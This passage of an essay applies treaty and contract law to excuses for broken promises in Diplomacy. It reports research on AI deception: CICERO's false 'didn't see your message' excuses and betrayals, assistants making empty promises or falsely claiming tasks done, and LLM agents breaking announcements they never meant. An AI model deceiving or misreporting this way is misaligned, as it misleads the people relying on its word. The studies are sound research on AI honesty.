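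Article 62 also says that no change of circumstances can end a treaty that establishes a boundary. Diplomacy's closest equivalent is a demilitarized zone. Two neighbors agree on one so that they can move their units elsewhere without watching each other, which they could hardly do if trouble elsewhere excused either of them for entering it. The comparison is loose, because players don't mean their zones to last forever, but it suggests that a player needs a better excuse for entering a zone than for withholding a support order.

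Governments also disagree about who should judge the plea. Britain argued in the Icelandic case that a changed circumstance never ends a treaty automatically or lets one side walk away unchallenged. In Britain's view, it only entitles a state to ask to end the treaty, and to take the matter to an outside body if the other side objects. The International Court of Justice didn't have to rule on this in general, because the 1961 agreement already sent such disputes to it. In Diplomacy, the promisor has to decide for itself whether to treat the promise as over, but other players can check its reasoning against the published positions from when it made the promise and when it wrote its orders.

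### Orders that become impossible or pointless

Contract law offers a simpler excuse for a promisor who can no longer do what it promised. In 1861 the owners of a London music hall agreed to let it for four concerts, but fire destroyed the hall before the first one. The organizers sued for what they had spent on advertising and preparations. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), the Queen's Bench accepted that someone who makes an unqualified contract must perform or pay damages, even if performance becomes unexpectedly burdensome or impossible. But Justice Blackburn held that this contract contained an implied condition. Both sides had made it on the basis that the hall would still exist, so the law excused both if the hall was destroyed through nobody's fault.

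The Diplomacy equivalent is a destroyed unit. If Germany drives the French army out of Picardy in the spring, the army has nowhere to retreat, and no other French unit can reach Belgium, France can't order the support it promised for the fall. By Blackburn's reasoning, France has not broken its promise, since neither player could have expected a destroyed army to give support. Someone strictly comparing the promise with France's orders would still find the promised order missing.

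This excuse fails if France promised "support" without naming a unit and has a fleet in the English Channel that could give it. It also fails if France made the order impossible itself, for instance by marching the army from Picardy to Brest, which doesn't border Belgium. The same is true if the army could have retreated safely to Burgundy, which does border Belgium, but France disbanded it to build a new one at home. Blackburn cites an old case about a ferryman who promised to carry a horse safely across a river. The horse drowned, and the ferryman had to pay for it only because he had overloaded the boat.

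Treaty law has a similar rule that also considers how long the impossibility lasts. Under Article 61 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can end a treaty for impossibility only if something indispensable to it has permanently disappeared. A temporary impossibility merely suspends the treaty. So if Italy has promised to support Turkey into Vienna whenever Turkey is ready, and an Austrian attack pushes the Italian army out of Tyrolia for a season, Italy owes no support that season but owes it again once the army is back.

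Sometimes the promisor could still perform, but the agreement no longer serves its purpose. C. S. Henry agreed to pay £75 for the daytime use of a flat in Pall Mall on 26 and 27 June 1902, when the coronation processions of Edward VII were due to pass. The King fell ill and the processions didn't take place. Although the contract never mentioned the processions, the Court of Appeal held in *Krell v Henry* (1903) that both parties had regarded them as the foundation of the contract, and that Henry didn't have to pay the £50 he still owed.

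Lord Justice Vaughan Williams limited this. He imagined someone who hires a cab to Epsom on Derby Day for £10, a price raised by the race. If the organizers call off the race, the passenger can still insist on the ride, because the passenger's reason for going does not concern the cabman. He reasoned the same way in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton*, about a boat hired for a royal naval review that was also cancelled because of the King's illness. Hutton had wanted to take people to see the review and then around the fleet. The fleet was still there to see, and the review was Hutton's purpose rather than the foundation of the contract.

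Both kinds of case occur on the board. If England's fleet enters Belgium unaided in the spring, the promised support has no purpose, and neither player would expect France to order it. But if England wanted Belgium as a base for attacking Germany, then makes peace with Germany over the summer, France can't refuse its support on the ground that England no longer has much use for Belgium. Like the cabman, France agreed to help with the journey, whatever England does on arrival.

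### Is anything in Diplomacy unforeseen?

If a change excuses a broken promise only when nobody foresaw it, then it seems that no change in Diplomacy ever will. Every player knows that neighbors attack, allies change sides and units disappear. The pieces are all in view, and the rules determine which moves each of them can make next.

Nobody can work through every combination of orders from seven powers, but that is a weak excuse here because France didn't need to do so to see that a German army might enter Burgundy.

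Foreseeing a risk does not settle who bears it, and the Queen's Bench judgment is good evidence for this. Blackburn thought the implied condition was even more obviously right for a living animal than for a theater, because an animal's life is plainly precarious. He also discusses an author who dies before finishing a book. The author's executors don't have to produce the book, even though everyone knows that authors die. He quotes the French jurist Pothier for the general rule that the loss of the thing owed frees the person who owed it, unless that person agreed to bear the risk of that particular misfortune.

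Lawyers can agree that a risk was foreseeable and still dispute who took it on. Krell's counsel told the Court of Appeal that there had always been a risk that the processions would not happen, that Henry had taken on this risk along with the view from the window, and that he could have asked for wording to protect himself. The judges rejected this argument for Henry's contract, but it would be a good one for a different contract, such as a bet on the weather.

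The Icelandic case was decided the other way because the agreement had dealt with the risk. Britain had wanted a right to go to court if Iceland extended its zone again, which Iceland then did. The International Court of Justice said that the dispute was exactly the kind the parties had anticipated, so Iceland couldn't use it to get out of the agreement. The Danube treaty likewise contained articles on water quality and nature that let the two states adapt the project as they learned more. New environmental knowledge was therefore a reason for Hungary to use those articles rather than abandon the treaty.

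It is more useful to ask which risks the promisor in Diplomacy took on than which ones it could foresee. Since England wanted a promise that would outlast the spring moves, France takes on the ordinary risk that a neighbor's move will make the support inconvenient. France probably doesn't take on the risk of losing the army, since both players can see that the army may not survive and that France couldn't give the support without it. Italy probably didn't agree to hand Turkey the game either, although Turkey could make a decent argument that Italy had if Turkey gave up Greece in return for an open-ended promise.

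This is looser than treaty law. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice repeated that the change "must have been unforeseen", and said that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases, to keep treaties stable. Diplomacy players have reason to limit the plea to exceptional cases too, but requiring the change to be unforeseen would leave them with no excuses, even for a destroyed army. Contract law's way of dividing up risks fits the game better.

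### The German army in Burgundy

France's excuse about Paris does badly on most of these requirements. Nothing suggests that England agreed to anything on the assumption that no German army would come near Paris. The support order is the same act as it was in the spring. It now puts France at a greater disadvantage, but that disadvantage comes from the sort of move that shouldn't release a player from a promise about the next phase. France didn't cause the problem by breaking its word, but that alone doesn't excuse it from keeping the promise.

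The International Court of Justice drew a distinction in the Danube case that helps France more, between a promise that no longer binds and one that someone has an excuse for breaking. Hungary had also pleaded a "state of necessity". The judges replied that necessity can never end a treaty. It can only excuse a state for failing to carry it out, and the duty revives as soon as the emergency is over.

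France can plead necessity with some force, since only the army in Picardy can save Paris. But the threat is far from fatal, so England has reason to blame France less without excusing it entirely. The promise covered only one set of orders, so it does not bind France again in the spring, though France may still owe England some amends.

The return of the duty once the excuse ends matters more with a standing promise. Suppose Turkey has agreed to keep its fleets out of the Black Sea, but sends one in because that is the only way to save Constantinople from an attack out of Bulgaria. Once the attack fails and the danger passes, Turkey has no excuse for staying, though it may have had one for entering. If the fleet sails on toward Sevastopol the following year, the emergency no longer explains the move.

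### Promises that nobody could have kept

A player who says "I couldn't do it" may have made a promise that was impossible to keep from the start. Suppose France promises to support England into Belgium this turn, but France's only spare army is in Marseilles. Marseilles doesn't border Belgium, so no later change on the board is what prevented the support.

Tang and colleagues call a promise like this an empty commitment. A typical case is "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chat assistant that cannot run again until the user writes. They test whether the speaker, when making the promise, had any way to carry it out in time. One can identify an empty commitment from the message and a description of what the speaker can do, without having to wait and see whether the promise is broken.

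They distinguish three ways for a promise to be empty, and all of them have Diplomacy counterparts.

| Why the promise is empty | Chat assistant | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker lacks the ability | Promises an email but has no email tool | Promises that a fleet in Trieste will support an attack on inland Budapest |
| The speaker can't act at that time | Promises a reminder for tomorrow but won't be running | Promises to build a fleet in the spring, when nobody can build |
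| Someone else would have to act | Promises that a colleague will call | Promises that Italy will leave Austria alone |

To find out how often assistants do this, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memories. They tested models on them in five setups. One had no tools, and one had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. Each of the other three had the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass the request to human staff.

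Four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses when they had no tools and no information about whether they would run again. They made empty promises in 37.2% of responses and falsely reported that the job was already done in 8.7%. The failure rate was lower for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, at 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. Giving the small models a scheduler reduced their rate to 14.8%, while telling them what they couldn't do, without giving them any tools, reduced it to 25.0%.

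The exact rates are uncertain, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge and graded its own replies. The automatic checker tended to label replies as empty promises when human annotators read them as polite refusals or requests for more details. After allowing for every such disagreement, Tang and colleagues put the small models' rate at no less than 31.5%. More than half of the requests came from handwritten templates, which produced more failures than real voice commands did. These results don't give a rate for Diplomacy, where players have a map in front of them and a fixed list of legal orders.

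The test carries over well, because a program can work out from the map which orders a unit could carry out. When a promise concerns a later phase, the program has to look ahead. An army in Paris can't support an attack on Belgium this spring, but it can move to Picardy and do so in the fall, so a spring promise of fall support from that army isn't empty, though it may be rash if Germany is likely to block the way. A promisor who knows it will need luck to keep its word has taken on that risk, and can't treat ordinary bad luck as a change of circumstances.

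A person or a language model may make an empty promise by misreading the map, without lying. Treaty law has a separate rule for mistakes about facts that already existed. Under Article 48 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can't use its mistake as an excuse if it helped to cause the mistake or if the circumstances should have alerted it. Every Diplomacy player can see the whole board, so France should have noticed that it couldn't give the support it promised from Marseilles. England could also have checked the map, so it has less reason to complain that it relied on the promise, but France still can't blame later events.

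## A third player's stab as an excuse

France will probably explain its broken promise to England by saying "But Germany stabbed me," rather than by using the language of treaty law. The claim will be true, because Germany was France's ally and the German army now threatens Paris. England still needs to know how Germany's stab led France to break its promise to England.

### What a stab does to a promise

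A stab occasionally makes the promised order impossible, as when Germany destroys France's army in Picardy. If the stab only cuts the support, France needs no excuse, because it wrote the order it promised. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, about half of the language models' orders to support a move failed, usually because an attack cut the support or dislodged the unit, or because the order was legal but had no effect. England should therefore read France's orders before complaining that its fleet never reached Belgium.

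In the Belgium example, the army can still give the support, but France wants it to defend Paris. A player who gives this excuse is saying that keeping the promise would now mean giving up too much. The strength of the excuse depends on what the player stood to lose and whether the unit went to defend it.

France might also say that the stab changed who its friends are. In the spring it had a quiet border with Germany and was free to help England, but now it has to rebuild its alliances. That explains a lot about France's behavior, but it is a poor excuse to give England, which hasn't attacked anyone. If anything, France needs England more after losing Germany. Prosnitz, in *Alliance-Breaking, Double-Crossing and the Balance of Power Principle*, calls a "shifting of alliances" a euphemism for a double-cross, though he allows that it may be a lesser kind. He also gives a respectable reason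 for changing sides: to stop an ally who is gaining much more from a joint war. This may be sound strategy, but it doesn't cancel promises to the ally left behind.

The plea is stronger when all three players made the agreement together. Suppose France, England and Germany agree to stay out of Belgium, and Germany marches in. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention* lets a state specially affected by such a breach suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, which would leave France's duties to England in place. But it also lets any innocent party suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Breaking an agreement to keep a province empty probably does that, since the agreement makes little sense once somebody has moved in. France could then enter Belgium too, though a separate promise to England about the English Channel would still stand.

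Sometimes a player uses the stab only as an excuse for taking something. Suppose France has wanted Belgium all along. It sends the army there, and when England complains, it points to the German army in Burgundy. The German army is a real threat, but it isn't why France ordered the move.

Such cover is useful because players often accept explanations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports what the expert player Markus Zijlstra saw while helping to develop CICERO, the Diplomacy-playing AI that Meta introduced in 2022. CICERO often stopped writing to a player once it had decided on a move that player would dislike. In the next phase, it would apologize for not seeing a message in time and say it would otherwise have changed its orders, an excuse Zijlstra presumes was common in the training data. The other player would often forgive the move as an honest mistake, unless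 CICERO had used the excuse on them before.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the tactics in messages from human games. Players who apologized for past moves tended to gain more supply centers that year (a correlation of 0.18). The correlation was the same for reasoning, a category that includes justifying past moves. Both correlations are weak, and all eight tactics in the study correlated positively with gaining centers, so the results don't show that apologizing wins centers.

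An experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy* comes closer to testing the effect. A model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by the small model Mistral-Small. Sincere apologies and lies both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Other models may be harder to persuade, but a promise-breaker has a motive to offer an excuse whether or not it is true, so England learns very little from hearing France blame the stab.

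### When the promisee broke its word first

England has a much weaker complaint if it broke its word first. Suppose France promised the support into Belgium in return for England staying out of the Channel, and an English fleet sails into the Channel in the spring. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention*, a material breach by one side of a two-party treaty entitles the other to end or suspend the treaty. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, or if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds. Moving the fleet into the Channel would meet that standard, but a small English lie about Norway would not.

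If France's promise carried an unstated condition that both sides keep their word, a breach by the other side would end it automatically. Article 60 instead lets the injured side choose whether to end the agreement, and France would lose that choice if it saw the fleet in the Channel and confirmed the support anyway.

Contract law has a related defense, the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, which lets one side withhold its own performance while the other side fails to perform. Greece argued before the International Court of Justice (2011) that states have this right too, but only over obligations that are reciprocal to those the other side has broken. On that view, the English fleet in the Channel would let France withhold the support it had promised in exchange, but not enter a demilitarized zone that the two had agreed on separately.

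Greece needed the defense because it had promised in a 1995 agreement not to object when its northern neighbor applied to join international organizations. The two countries were in dispute over the neighbor's name, Macedonia, and in 2008 Greece objected to its joining NATO. Greece said the neighbor had broken the agreement first, in several ways. In the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), the judges found only one such breach. The neighbor's army had used a banned symbol in 2004 and stopped that year after Greece complained. The judges held that this wasn't a material breach, and that Greece hadn't shown its objection four years later was a response to it.

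The same gap is easy to see in Diplomacy. If an English fleet enters the Channel in 1902 and leaves when France protests, France can't excuse withholding support in 1904 just by citing the incident. It would have to show that the fleet was the reason it withheld support.

Prosnitz describes a more tempting case, in which Austria opened a game by allying with Italy, Russia and Turkey, and immediately double-crossed Italy and Russia. Later Austria thought it had made a deal with Russia. Russia, feeling that "one good turn deserved another", double-crossed Austria, which soon lost almost everything. Russia knew about the first betrayal when it made the second deal, so that betrayal was a reason to refuse the deal and hardly an excuse for breaking it, even though most players will feel that Austria deserved what it got.

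In a separate opinion that the International Court of Justice summarizes, Judge Bruno Simma worried that the contract defense invites abuse between states. Usually one side says the other broke the agreement, the other denies it, and no court decides. He thought Article 60 had put reactions to a breach on a "necessary leash" and that the defense had no place outside that article. *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012) argues that the defense may still have an independent but limited role. Diplomacy has no court either, which favors Simma's caution, but all the players can see some breaches on the board, such as an English fleet in the Channel.

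### When the promisor feared a stab

A player can also excuse a broken promise by claiming to have expected a stab. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which CICERO, playing Austria, attacked the human playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had thought Russia would "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab it.

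Park and colleagues use the exchange as an example of betrayal, in a wider dispute about CICERO's honesty. The reply is a weak excuse because it mentions an opportunity Russia had, but nothing Russia had done. Easy gains in Turkey might even have kept Russia busy for a while. In *Preventing the Stab!*, Hurst advises players to make sure that a dangerous ally can profit more by moving elsewhere. The reply also may not give the real reason for the attack, because CICERO pairs a language model with separate planning algorithms, and it produced the false "didn't see your message" excuse in much the same position.

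Anyone can plead this kind of fear at any time, because allies usually have units within reach of each other, orders are secret, and nobody can check what a player expected. If fear alone were a good enough excuse, it would also give players more reason to be afraid. Russia would know that Austria could attack and plead fear, so Russia would have a reason to fear Austria and attack first. Hobbes's demand for some new fact is meant to prevent this, but it leaves open which facts are good enough.

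A fact supports the fear to the extent that it is more common before a stab than at other times. Let $S$ mean that Russia is about to stab Austria, and let $E$ be what Austria has noticed. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\neg S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \neg S)}.$$

Hurst says that in postal games most players stop writing to an ally they plan to stab, and that the ally may well answer the silence with a "pre-emptive strike". But he also says that overconfident allies stop writing late in the game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Austria puts the chance of a stab by Russia at one in five, and that 80% of allies who plan a stab go silent, as do 40% of those who don't. Russia's silence then raises the chance of a stab to one in three. Austria should worry, but Russia is still more likely to be loyal.

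Unit movements are better evidence. Hurst tells players to give more weight to where an ally's armies are heading than to the ally's assurances. A Russian army in Galicia borders both Vienna and Budapest, and a loyal Russia seldom has reason to move there. If 60% of stabbers would make that move but only 6% of loyal allies would, the same starting odds become 5 to 2 in favor of a stab, or a chance of about 71%.

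Warnings from other players are weaker evidence than they seem, because Austria's rivals want to split the alliance and will send warnings whether or not they are true. Hurst expects many of them to be worthless. They become useful when Austria can check them against the board or Russia's own statements. Prosnitz mentions that players sometimes prove double-dealing by sending each other copies of letters, which would be much stronger evidence than a rumor.

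Austria and Russia reveal their orders at the same time, so if Austria says it expected an attack that turn, everyone can also check whether Russia had ordered one. If Russia's armies were all marching on Turkey, Austria's fear was mistaken, though it might still have been reasonable. This check doesn't work if Austria says it expected the attack the following year. Russia will fight back once Austria has attacked, so its later orders can't show what it would have done if Austria hadn't.

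Even a well-founded fear doesn't justify every response. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice said that "mere apprehension" of a danger was not enough for a plea of necessity. The judges were just as strict about breach. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute dam scheme in November 1991, and in May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was ending the treaty. The judges held that Hungary had acted too soon, even though it had predicted the breach correctly, because Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until it diverted the river in October 1992.

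That rule is too harsh for Diplomacy, where a player who waits for proof may lose two centers. A reasonable compromise is to let the fear excuse precautions. With a Russian army in Galicia, Austria could be forgiven for garrisoning Vienna with a unit it had promised to use elsewhere. It would need much better evidence to be forgiven for attacking Warsaw.

### Four tests

If the stab actually happened, four tests determine whether it excuses the broken promise. They resemble the conditions for necessity that the International Court of Justice applied to Hungary, but players can check them more easily than the judges could check Hungary's claims about the ecology of the Danube.

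Like any other change on the board, the stab has to come after the promise, and it also has to come before the promisor writes its orders. Suppose the German army is in Munich when the players write their fall orders, and enters Burgundy that turn. If France has moved its army to Paris instead of giving the promised support, it may cite the German move as justification. But France learned of the move when England did, so the move can't be why France withheld the support, unless somebody had warned France.

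For a third player's stab to excuse a broken promise, the order that broke the promise has to defend against the threat. One of the judge prompts in *Democratizing Diplomacy* has a label for pressure, but pressure alone isn't enough, since a player under attack can still use its units for something else. The test is what the order would have done if the attack had come. The move from Picardy to Paris passes. A counterattack from Picardy into Burgundy fails, even though it looks defensive, because if the German army in Burgundy moves to Paris, it gets in, and the French army only takes the province it left.

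The excuse also fails if France had a less harmful order that would have worked. The Danube judges thought Hungary could have protected Budapest's drinking water by treating it, even though that would have cost more. So if France had a second army in Gascony, next to Paris, it should have sent that one, even if it had been planning to use it against Spain.

Notice also matters, because the same order hurts England less if England hears about it in time. Under Article 65 of the *Vienna Convention*, a state that wants to end or suspend a treaty must tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why. A state that didn't can still give its reasons later if another party accuses it of a violation. That works for governments, which have years to argue, but in Diplomacy an explanation given after the orders are revealed comes too late for England to find another supporter.

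Finally, the promisor must not have helped cause the stab. France has no excuse if it invited the German army into Burgundy. The judges held that Hungary couldn't have relied on necessity even if the danger had been real, because it had helped "by act or omission" to bring the situation about.

### Five versions of the Belgium promise

Each version below changes the original example only in France's fall orders, its warning to England, or the reason for the German move.

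| France's fall orders | Stab between promise and orders? | Order answers the threat? | Least harmful order available? | Stab independent of France? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picardy to Paris, with notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broken, with a fair excuse |
| Picardy to Paris, in silence | Yes | Yes | Yes, but France could have warned England | Yes | Broken, with a weaker excuse |
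| Picardy to Belgium, for France's own gain | Yes | No | No | Yes | Broken, no excuse |
| Picardy holds, Brest to the English Channel against England | Yes | No | No | Yes | Broken, no excuse |
| Picardy to Paris, after France arranged the German entry | Yes | Only in appearance | No | No | Broken, no excuse |

Moving to Belgium is worse than withholding help, because if England's fleet moves there too, the two units collide and France has blocked the move it promised to support. That France was about to lose Paris and needed a center to replace it is a poor excuse, because it would also excuse any player who had lost a center for taking one from anybody.

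The fleet from Brest can't reach Paris, which is inland, so the Channel move does nothing to stop Germany. The case is harder to judge if the army goes to Paris in the same turn. France then has an excuse for withholding the support but not for attacking England, and a judge should consider the two orders separately. The attack still casts doubt on the excuse, because if France was planning war with England, it would probably have withheld the support anyway.

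The orders and positions in the arranged version are identical to those in one of the versions where the German attack was genuine. To tell them apart, someone has to read the messages between France and Germany. The fall orders offer a hint, since a German army that was there only for show will probably not try to enter Paris. Germany might still double-cross France and attack Paris in earnest, in which case the danger would be real, but France would have allowed it by agreeing to the German move.

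Reasonable judges who agree on these facts could still disagree about the excuse. One might think that any threat to a home center justifies a defensive move, while another might say that France should accept losing Paris if it has plenty of other centers. The tests also leave out what England loses, which the necessity rule covers by requiring that the act not seriously harm an essential interest of the other side. If England would collapse without Belgium and France would only be weaker without Paris, a judge could fairly say that France should have given the support.

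People also disagree about whether France must warn England that the support isn't coming. France may fear that England will pass the warning on to Germany, which could then send its army into Picardy as the French army leaves. France could reduce that risk by not saying where its army will go, but England might guess, and some judges would accept the remaining risk as a reason for silence.

France may have provoked the stab itself. Suppose Germany entered Burgundy because France had broken a promise to Germany the year before. The treaty rule against self-inflicted changes applies only if the state broke an obligation to another party to the same treaty. Germany is not a party to France's promise to England, so France could still use the excuse under that rule. The necessity rule is broader and would deny France the excuse if it had contributed to the danger at all. The narrower rule seems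 fairer where the quarrel was old and France could not have expected it to affect England. But if France stabbed Germany in the same spring that it promised England support, it should have expected Germany to retaliate.

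## Promises that were sincere when made and later dropped

France may also break a promise when nobody has stabbed it. It may sincerely promise to support England into Belgium, then decide that the army would do more good elsewhere. If England complains, France can reply that it meant the promise at the time. Meta's researchers defended CICERO in much the same way. This is a good answer to an accusation of lying, but England may instead be complaining that France didn't keep its word.

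### Lying, breaking a promise and keeping quiet

England could complain that France never meant the promise, that France didn't keep it, or that France changed its plan and let England keep relying on the old one. Let $a$ be the promised order, $P_0$ the orders France plans when it makes the promise, $P_t$ the orders it plans at a later time $t$ before the deadline, and $A$ the orders it submits.

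- France did not mean the promise if $a \notin P_0$.
- France did not keep the promise if $a \notin A$.
- France did not tell England of the change if $a \in P_0$ but $a \notin P_t$, and France had time to write to England and didn't.

Any of these failures can happen alone. Suppose France promises the support while planning to send the army into Burgundy, then hears that Germany will block the move and orders the support after all. France lied but kept its promise, and England will probably never find out. If France instead promises sincerely, then changes its mind, tells England at once and sends the army elsewhere, it has broken the promise without lying or hiding anything.

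Not telling an ally about a change of plan is the easiest failure to miss when it is the only one. In a game played by email, France might sincerely promise England support on Monday, decide on Tuesday to use the army elsewhere, and return to its original plan on Thursday. England gets the support, but on Wednesday it turned down a German offer of help because it was counting on France, which then had no plan to help.

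Comparing the messages with the orders shows whether France broke the promise and whether it sent a warning. But the messages and orders are the same whether France lied or changed its mind later without saying so. Telling a lie from a change of mind requires evidence of what France was planning when it made the promise.

### How CICERO chose its words and its moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how CICERO based its messages on its plans. A planning module chose CICERO's orders for the current turn and a plausible set of orders for the player it was writing to. The paper calls these two sets of orders an intent. A language model then wrote a message to fit the intent, so CICERO was supposed to offer England support only if its current plan included that support.

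To train CICERO's language model to write honest messages, the researchers needed human messages matched with the plans behind them. They couldn't use the orders that each sender later submitted, because some senders had lied and others had changed their plans after writing. So they trained another model to predict players' orders from conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. They gave it each conversation only up to the message in question, so that its predictions would reflect the sender's plans at that point.

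Experts judged about 93% of CICERO's unfiltered messages from 126 game situations to be consistent with its plan. In a separate test, a filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. The researchers concede that CICERO occasionally sent contradictory messages in real games.

Even a message that matched CICERO's plan could soon be out of date, because CICERO computed a new intent every time it sent or received a message and played the latest one at the end of the turn. Suppose CICERO is playing France and agrees to support England into Belgium, as its current plan includes. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. CICERO replans, rates the attack higher, and orders it at the deadline. The promise matched the plan when CICERO sent it, but computing a new plan does not by itself send England a correction.

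What CICERO had said did have some influence on its final choice, but not much. In simplified notation, it picked the orders $x$ that maximized

$$u(x) + \lambda \log \tau(x), \quad \lambda = 0.003,$$

where $u(x)$ is the value CICERO expected from those orders and $\tau(x)$ is the estimated probability that a human player would give them after the same conversation. Suppose, to invent a number, that such a human would be a hundred times as likely to keep a certain promise as to break it. The second term then favors keeping it by $0.003 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.014$, and CICERO would break the promise for any larger gain in expected value. The researchers set $\lambda$ low so that CICERO could depart from the usual human move when that move was a poor one. The formula has no separate term for keeping promises. A promise affected CICERO's choice only because human players tend to do what they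 have said.

CICERO's promises about later turns were even less connected to its own plans. The intent behind them came from a model that imitated human players, not from the planning module. If CICERO had made France's spring promise about the fall, the message would have reflected what a human France would probably do then. It is hard to say that CICERO could have meant such a promise, because it had not yet chosen any fall orders.

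### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of those colleagues, went further, saying it would never intentionally backstab. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his defense that CICERO's messages matched its plans at the time, but that its plans sometimes changed. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, says that CICERO performed better when it didn't lie.

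Park and colleagues reply that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it and then uphold it. They cite a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed on a demilitarized zone with England and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. Lewis could call this a change of mind, but by Park and colleagues' standard CICERO still failed to be honest.

This part of the dispute is largely about what "honest" means. Lewis was claiming that CICERO meant what it said, and a broken promise doesn't refute that. But most people also expect an honest player to keep its promises, and CICERO's design did very little to make it keep them.

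In the same game, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues say that this can't have been a change of mind, because CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise.

*We need to talk about Cicero* considers an innocent explanation, that each message could in principle have matched CICERO's plan when it was sent, because CICERO replanned after every message. CICERO would then have had to plan to attack England while writing to Germany, to defend England while writing to England, and to attack again when it went back to writing to Germany. The essay calls this explanation absurd. It also argues that CICERO's internal workings matter less than whether its messages and moves worked together to mislead another player.

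The innocent explanation is more plausible for CICERO than for a person, because CICERO replanned constantly and sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plan. Still, the messages alone favor Park and colleagues' interpretation. A record of CICERO's intents during that conversation could settle the question. Such a record is feasible, since Wongkamjan and colleagues logged CICERO's intents in 24 later games, though they used them to measure persuasion.

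Even if the plan did keep changing, the defense would still be weak. According to the essay, an intention needs some stability. When a message from anyone can overturn the plan a few seconds later, "I'm planning to support you at the moment" would be more accurate than "I will support you." England could treat the more accurate sentence as a forecast and keep looking for help.

The human players in those 24 games trusted CICERO less than they trusted each other. They marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans, even though the researchers' rather imprecise detector found fewer broken commitments from CICERO than from the humans. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that what CICERO says is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". His study's counts don't support so strong a claim.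 The players knew that there was a bot in the game, which may have made them suspicious. They may also have noticed broken promises of alliance, which the detector could not detect because it checked only promises about particular moves.

### Asking players what they plan

Human players don't log their intents, but researchers can ask them whether they mean each message as they send it. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had people play Diplomacy through a chat bot that held back each message until its sender had marked it as the truth or a lie. They told the players that a liar typically says something they know is false to deceive the listener. Players sent 17,289 messages over twelve games and marked about 5% of them as lies.

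These labels are good evidence of sincerity because players gave them before they knew how the turn would go. They don't measure how often players broke promises, because many messages contain no promise and a player may still break a promise they marked as true. Players also had to choose between two labels, so anyone still undecided had no accurate option. Each label applies to a whole message, which could contain several truths and one lie.

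Wongkamjan and colleagues collected similar labels and compared some of them with the players' orders. In one exchange, Germany asked France, a human player, to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed and marked the reply as truthful, then moved into Burgundy. In another, England told Germany that it was holding London, marked the message as truthful, then moved its army from London to Edinburgh. The researchers interpret both as cases where players were honest and then decided to break their word. England's message was about the current turn, so the board can't have changed between the message and England's orders.

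It is hard to say how often players drop promises they made sincerely. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by humans, expert reviewers saw 16 as lies, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. The other 13 might be sincere promises that players later dropped, but some may be messages that the senders labeled carelessly or the experts misjudged. The senders also marked 72 messages as lies that the experts did not recognize. Even outside experts with access to the orders are evidently poor judges of what a Diplomacy player meant.

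Researchers can ask language models directly what they plan to do. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six simple games for ten rounds at a time. In each round, every agent first wrote down privately what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then announced their actions in turn, read all the announcements, and chose what to do.

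Shi and colleagues could therefore check whether an agent meant its announcement separately from whether it kept it. If the announcement differed from the private plan, the agent didn't mean it. If the final action differed from the announcement, the agent broke it. Their premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that the agent hadn't meant in the first place:

$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\text{announcements that the agent neither meant nor kept}}{\text{announcements that the agent did not keep}}.$$

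The three models all behaved very differently from one game to another, even when every agent in the group ran on the same model.

| Model | Game with few broken announcements | Game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

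In the cases where agents broke their announcements most often, they had usually planned to break them. The premeditation rate was above 96% for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which a group splits the bill and each member orders a cheap or an expensive meal. If Diplomacy promises were like these announcements, the excuse "I meant it at the time" would nearly always be false.

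GPT-5.2 did the opposite in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone loses unless at least one agent pays a cost. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements were premeditated. It made a sincere announcement and then broke it in 27.9% of all cases, more often in later rounds. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the cost to others who had shown they were willing to pay. They call this impulsive deviation, but an agent that sees from the other announcements that somebody else will volunteer may have a good reason to change its mind.

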